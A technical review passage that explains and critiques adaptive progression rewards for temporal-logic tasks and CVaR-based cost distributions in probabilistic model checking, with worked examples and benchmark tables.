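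Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, object that this method and similar ones typically assume that the other agents' strategies stay fixed. They instead study opponents, such as a pirate trying to intercept a ship. The ship can avoid any given pirate strategy, but no single route avoids them all, so it has to adapt. This limits the scope of the 2022 method, which was designed for teams with a common task.

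### Rewards that adapt during training

Kwon and colleagues want a single agent to get as far as possible in a task even if it can't finish, for instance because the office where it should deliver coffee is locked. They specify tasks as co-safe formulas, so any success can be recognized after finitely many steps.

They first measure how far each automaton state q is from completion. This distance to acceptance, d(q), is 0 for accepting states. For other states from which completion is still possible, it is

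d(q) = min [d(q′) + h(q, q′)],

where the minimum is over the possible next states q′. The term h(q, q′) estimates how hard the transition is. It equals log₂(2ⁿ / m), where n is the number of different labels and m is the number of label combinations that trigger the transition. States from which the agent can no longer succeed get a large fixed value, the number of labels times the number of automaton states.

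In their example, a robot on a grid has to collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. The distance is 1 once the robot has one of the two flags, and 15 after it touches the yellow flag. At the start it is 2, because two of the eight label combinations include both orange and blue and would complete the task immediately (log₂(8/2) = 2). On the grid, however, the robot can't be at two flags at once. Because the distance depends only on the formula, it can be a poor measure of how hard a task is.

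The progression reward is the reduction in distance, d(q) − d(q′), or 0 if the distance doesn't fall. It is also 0 if the automaton could later return from q′ to q, so the agent can't earn it repeatedly for the same transition. The hybrid reward combines the progression reward with a small penalty for every step in which the automaton state stays the same.

Neither reward works well in the example. The robot has 25 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can collect a blue flag at step 10 and then run out of time, or collect orange at step 16 and blue at step 20. Each flag earns a progression reward of 1, so the policy that leaves the task incomplete scores 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, while the one that completes it scores 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34. With the hybrid reward, driving straight into the yellow flag scores highest of the three policies considered, because it ends the episode and stops the penalties.

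The adaptive method corrects the distances during training. After every N episodes, the software checks how often the agent completes the task. If the success rate is too low, it adds a number θ to the distance of every state that is no closer to completion than the best state the current policy reaches. Suppose the robot has learned to collect only the blue flag, and θ = 100. The distance at the start rises from 2 to 102, and the distance with one flag rises from 1 to 101, but the distance at completion stays 0. The first flag therefore still earns 102 − 101 = 1, while the second now earns 101. The complete policy scores 0.9¹⁵ + 101 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 13.85 and the incomplete one still 0.39:

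| Policy | Progression | Hybrid | Progression after update | Hybrid after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag only | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| Both flags | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 | 12.97 |
| Straight to the yellow flag | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |

Theorem 1 of the paper states that after some finite number of updates, there is a reward function for which an optimal policy also makes the best possible progress. The proof requires θ to be larger than σ / (p·γᴴ⁻¹), where σ is how much more expected reward the current policy earns than a policy that makes more progress, p is the probability of the path on which the other policy makes more progress, and H is the maximum episode length. Since p is unknown in advance, users have to find a large enough θ by experiment.

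The theorem also concerns only the reward function, and does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the optimal policy. Kwon and colleagues define a policy's progress by the best automaton state it can reach, however unlikely it is to get there, so a policy that completes the task once in a thousand attempts counts as having made full progress.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe. Under the progression reward, an agent that touches the yellow flag loses only its later rewards. Suppose one route completes the task safely in 20 steps, and another takes 10 steps but has a 60% chance of ending at the yellow flag. If only the final reward matters, the risky route is worth more, at 0.4 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.155 times that reward, compared with 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135 times for the safe route. Increasing θ doesn't help, because it raises the value of both routes by the same factor.

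### Results in four domains

Kwon and colleagues tested the adaptive rewards in four simulated domains:

- Office world: fetch coffee and mail on a grid and deliver them to the office, avoiding obstacles.
- Taxi world: pick up a passenger and drive to the right destination.
- Water world: touch floating balls of different colours in a given order.
- HalfCheetah: control the six joints of a running robot so that it passes five locations.

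Each domain had a deterministic version, a noisy one in which actions sometimes go wrong, and an infeasible one in which the agent can't reach some subgoals. Each method ran 10 times. The main baselines were three algorithms for reward machines, all with shaping based on state values φ. A simpler baseline gave the agent a reward of 1 whenever the distance to acceptance fell.

Agents generally learned better policies, and learned them faster, with the adaptive rewards. These agents reached a 100% success rate in most deterministic environments but did worse in noisy ones. Their advantage over the baselines was clearest in the infeasible environments, where agents using the reward-machine algorithms failed to learn effectively. Kwon and colleagues explain that the baselines' shaping can give the same value to completing a subgoal and to hitting an obstacle, since both may end the episode.

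A lack of partial rewards doesn't explain the difference, at least in the deterministic office and taxi worlds. The evaluation gave one point per subgoal, which might seem to favour a method that rewards subgoals during training, so Kwon and colleagues also gave the reward-machine algorithms a reward of 1 for each intermediate step in those two environments. This made the algorithms perform worse.

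The exception was the noisy office world, where two of the three reward-machine algorithms did better than the adaptive rewards. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the agent may have settled on fetching coffee from the nearest place, which made the rest of the route longer. This resembles the flag example, where an early reward drew the robot towards the wrong flag. It suggests that the updates don't always correct the problem in practice. In HalfCheetah, the simple baseline did about as well as the adaptive rewards, probably because the five locations are equally far apart, so a reward of 1 for each is already appropriate.

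The method also needs some tuning. In the infeasible taxi and water worlds, training converged with θ between 2,000 and 10,000, but more slowly when updates were further apart. When the task was feasible, longer intervals helped because the agent had more time to explore before the rewards changed. Kwon and colleagues leave extending the method to several agents for future work.

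## Computing the full range of costs and risks

In the 2024 paper on cost distributions, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues start from a fully known model, so their method involves no learning. They compute every possible total cost of a policy, along with its probability. Model checkers such as PRISM could already compute the average cost.

### How an average can hide danger

In the paper's main example, a robot has to visit two places on a map. Most steps cost 1, and obstacles cost 35. A step through mud always costs 3. A step over ground littered with nails costs 5 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise.

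Suppose the robot has one step left and can take it through either mud or nails. The nails cost 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 on average, which is less than the mud's cost of 3. But in the worst 30% of cases, the nails cost (0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.3 ≈ 3.67 on average, while the mud still costs 3. The better choice depends on whether the robot's owner cares more about the average cost or the bad cases.

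However, nails are sometimes the better choice even for a cautious robot. Over three steps the mud costs 9, but the nails cost only about 8.49 on average in the worst 30% of cases, because several punctures in a row are rare. A method for limiting risk therefore has to consider a route's total cost rather than judge each step separately.

The average over the worst share of outcomes is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. Its definition builds on a simpler measure, the value-at-risk. VaR_α(X) is the smallest number that the cost X stays at or below with probability at least α. Then

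CVaR_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ VaR_ν(X) dν, with ν running from α to 1.

At α = 0.7, CVaR is the average cost over the worst 30% of outcomes. For one step over nails, VaR₀.₇ is 1, and it would still be 1 if a puncture cost 5,000 instead of 5, whereas CVaR would increase. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues also describe CVaR as the expected loss when the loss is at least VaR, but this doesn't always hold for discrete costs. Every outcome on the nails costs at least 1, so that description would give 1.8 instead of 3.67.

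### From a query to a distribution

A distributional query consists of a cost, a property of its distribution, and a co-safe formula that determines when to stop adding up the cost. The property can be one such as the average, the variance, the most likely value, VaR or CVaR. If the policy has not been chosen, a query can be used to find one that minimises or maximises the average or CVaR. In the robot example, one query is used to find the lowest possible CVaR₀.₇ of the cost added up until the robot has visited g₁ and then g₂, written ◇(g₁ ∧ ◇g₂). A run that never satisfies the formula has infinite cost.

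With a fixed policy, the model becomes a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no choices. The first of the paper's three algorithms computes the cost distribution of such a chain. It keeps a table of the probability of each combination of state and cost so far, and updates it one step at a time. It stops when the total probability of runs whose outcome is still undecided is at most ε, a number the user sets.

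In the example of the robot on the landing, suppose each move costs 1. If the robot moves slowly, it gets across after one move with probability 1/2, after two with probability 1/4, and so on. After ten moves, the chance that it is still on the landing is 1/1,024, so with ε = 0.001 the algorithm stops there. If the robot moves fast, it gets across in one move with probability 0.95 and otherwise never arrives. The average cost of getting across is then infinite, as it would be for any nonzero chance of a fall. The distribution shows a cost of 1 with probability 0.95 and an infinite cost with probability 0.05.

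Each computed probability is within ε of the true one. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues state this as μ(i) ≤ μ̂(i) ≤ μ(i) + ε, where μ(i) is the true probability of cost i and μ̂(i) is the computed one. The first inequality can't hold for every i unless the two distributions are identical, since both sum to 1, but their argument supports an error of at most ε in either direction.

This bound doesn't apply to the average or CVaR. For the slow crossing, the algorithm counts the open runs as if they had ended after ten moves and gets an average of 1.998 instead of 2. The error would be much larger if the rare long runs had very high costs.

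### Choosing a policy by average cost or by risk

Ordinary value iteration finds the policy with the lowest average cost. It stores one number for each state, the estimated average cost from there on, and repeatedly updates it from the numbers for possible next states. The second algorithm, distributional value iteration, comes from research on reinforcement learning and stores a distribution for each state instead. In each round, it does the following for every state and action:

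1. Mix the distributions of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
2. Add the cost of the action, which shifts the mixture.
3. Fit the result to a fixed number of points.

The software then keeps the distribution for the action with the lowest average cost. The third step prevents the number of possible costs from growing without limit. For instance, with 201 evenly spaced points between 0 and 600, a cost of 100 falls between the points 99 and 102, so the software splits its probability between them. This preserves the average but spreads the distribution slightly.

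The algorithm converges to the best policy if there is only one, but may not converge if several are equally good. Its stopping threshold doesn't bound the error in either case. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues therefore run the first algorithm on the finished policy, which gives an accurate distribution for that policy even if a slightly better one exists.

Minimising CVaR is harder, because the best next action can depend on how much the robot has already spent. The third algorithm uses the formula

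CVaR_α(X) = min over b of { b + E[(X − b)⁺] / (1 − α) },

where (X − b)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds b, or 0 if it doesn't. The minimum occurs at b = VaR_α(X). For one step over nails at α = 0.7, b = 1 gives 1 + 0.2 × 4 / 0.3 ≈ 3.67, as before, while b = 3 gives 4.33.

The number b works like a budget. For a fixed starting budget, the robot has to minimise its expected overspending, so it only needs to know its current state and remaining budget. The algorithm includes the remaining budget in the state and reduces it by the cost of each action. It tries a list of evenly spaced starting budgets and returns the policy with the lowest CVaR.

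Earlier researchers had worked out the theory for budgets that can take any value. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues made it practical by rounding the remaining budget down to the next value on the list after each action. By their convergence lemma, if neighbouring budgets are ς apart, the CVaR of the resulting policy exceeds the lowest possible CVaR by O(ς), roughly a constant times ς. A fine enough list therefore brings its CVaR as close to the minimum as the user wants.

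The lemma doesn't give the constant, so a user with a list of 101 budgets can't tell how far the policy might be from the optimum. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues prove the lemma in an extended version of the paper by bounding the error from a single rounding, but a long run can involve hundreds of roundings, whose errors can add up. The lemma also doesn't cover the error from storing each distribution at a fixed number of points.

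### Results on the benchmarks

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues tested their PRISM extension on five models that require choosing a policy: a game of ten bets, a submarine looking for treasure, a robot crossing a 150 × 150 grid with obstacles, a drone that must cover three waypoints with help from a human operator, and a robot that must recharge its battery. In the table, "neutral" is the policy that minimises average cost and "sensitive" is the one that minimises CVaR. All costs are estimates from distributional value iteration.

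| Model | Average, neutral | Average, sensitive | CVaR, neutral | CVaR, sensitive | Seconds, neutral | Seconds, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 61.9 | 85.3 | 98.0 | 92.2 | under 1 | 36 |
| Treasure | 359.3 | 370.1 | 474.6 | 458.6 | under 1 | 72 |
| Obstacles | 402.7 | 402.9 | 479.2 | 478.4 | 97 | 15,051 |
| Drone | 123.8 | 134.9 | 168.8 | 169.1 | 4 | 2,366 |
| Battery | 184.0 | 184.6 | 382.0 | 380.9 | 108 | 9,384 |

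The paper doesn't state the risk level α behind these figures. Its terrain example uses 0.7 and another illustration uses 0.9, so readers can't tell from the paper alone whether 92.2 is the average over the worst 30% of betting games or the worst 10%. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues provide the models and property files on a supporting web page.

The betting game shows the clearest trade-off. The player starts with 5, and the cost is 100 minus the money left at the end. The neutral policy leaves the player with 38.1 on average but only 2.0 in the bad cases, while the sensitive policy leaves 14.7 and 7.8. Many players would not give up 23.4 on average to gain 5.8 in the bad cases.

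In the obstacle model, minimising CVaR took over four hours and lowered it by only 0.8. Both CVaR figures have an error of about 2%, or nearly 10 units. If the two errors go in the same direction, which seems likely, the true reduction is at most about 1. For the drone, value iteration underestimated the neutral policy's CVaR, which is really 169.6, and this makes the sensitive policy look worse on both measures. The sensitive policy actually lowers CVaR by about 0.5 but makes the average mission about 9% longer.

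Rounding the budgets may partly explain these small gains. In the obstacle model, the listed budgets are 6 apart. If a move takes one unit of time, a budget of 480 falls to 479, which the algorithm rounds down to 474. Each such move uses up 6 units of budget instead of 1, so even the largest budget, 600, runs out after 100 moves. From then on, all cost counts as overspending, and the algorithm only minimises the average. In the battery model, the budgets are 10 apart, so the effect should be even stronger.

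In the betting game, by contrast, the budgets are 1 apart and all costs are whole numbers, so rounding changes nothing. CVaR also fell by the largest percentage in that game. Tests on smaller models fit this explanation too, since longer lists of budgets generally led to lower CVaR. But computing time grew in proportion to the length of the list, so a list with budgets 1 apart would take about 25 hours for the obstacle model.

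Even so, the method handles larger models than some earlier methods. The obstacle model has about 23,000 states, or 2.3 million once the algorithm adds the budget. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues report that an earlier method for CVaR needed more than two hours for about 3,000 states.

They also compared the first two algorithms on Markov chains, where there is no policy to choose. For a contract-signing protocol with 9.6 million states, the forward computation took 1 second and value iteration took 4,345 seconds, because value iteration computes a distribution for every state, not just the initial one. The forward computation slows down when the total cost can take many different values. On the largest version of Herman's protocol, which lets a ring of computers recover from errors, it took 2,369 seconds and value iteration took 1,234.

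### Models with uncertain parameters

All of this assumes exact probabilities, but the fourth chapter of the dissertation covers parametric models, in which the probabilities depend on uncertain parameters. According to the abstract, ElSayed-Aly developed an algorithm that optimises the "weighted expected value of accumulated rewards" and uses a joint distribution over the parameters to find less conservative policies.

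The terrain example can show what "less conservative" means. Suppose the probability of a puncture is 0.2 on nine maps out of ten and 0.6 on the tenth. A planner that assumes the worst map calculates an expected cost of 3.4 for a step over nails and chooses the mud. A planner that weights the maps by how common they are calculates an expected cost of 1.96 for the same step and chooses the nails.

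The abstract gives no error bound or separate test results for this algorithm, and ElSayed-Aly's bibliography pages list no paper on it. Since the algorithm optimises an expected value, it apparently doesn't minimise CVaR when the parameters are uncertain.

### Later work on reward distributions

The 2024 method requires costs that are whole numbers or fractions the user can scale up to whole numbers. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction for Markov chains in *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*. They compute the averages of X, X², X³ and so on by solving linear equations, then fit a combination of smooth curves, called Erlang distributions, to these averages. In their example, a drone flight uses 7.51 units of energy on average, but few flights use close to that amount because the distribution has two peaks.

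The fitted curve approaches the true distribution as the number of averages and curves grows, but the theory doesn't give the size of the error for a particular number of them. With three averages and three curves, the largest gap between the fitted and simulated cumulative probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.17 across seven models. Sometimes the averages alone are enough for a firm conclusion. For the drone, they imply that energy use stays at or below 15 with a probability of at least 0.68, whatever the shape of the distribution.

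Ji and colleagues report that their curves were more accurate than histograms on four of five models with whole-number costs. The histograms, which apparently come from the method of Elsayed-Aly and colleagues, had gaps of up to 0.42. The forward computation's gap is never larger than ε, so the histograms must instead be coarser distributions like those in value iteration. For a fixed policy with whole-number costs, the forward computation is still more accurate if it finishes in a reasonable time. Ji and colleagues don't search for a better policy.

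In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) instead sample random runs of the model. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality to bound the error of the whole cumulative distribution at once, then derive bounds on quantities such as CVaR. The inequality implies that about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate every cumulative probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states the model has. This guarantee is weaker than that of the forward computation, since there is up to a 5% chance that some estimate is off by more than 0.01. Rare runs with extremely high costs can also fall within the 0.01 error, so an upper bound on CVaR requires a known limit on the cost.
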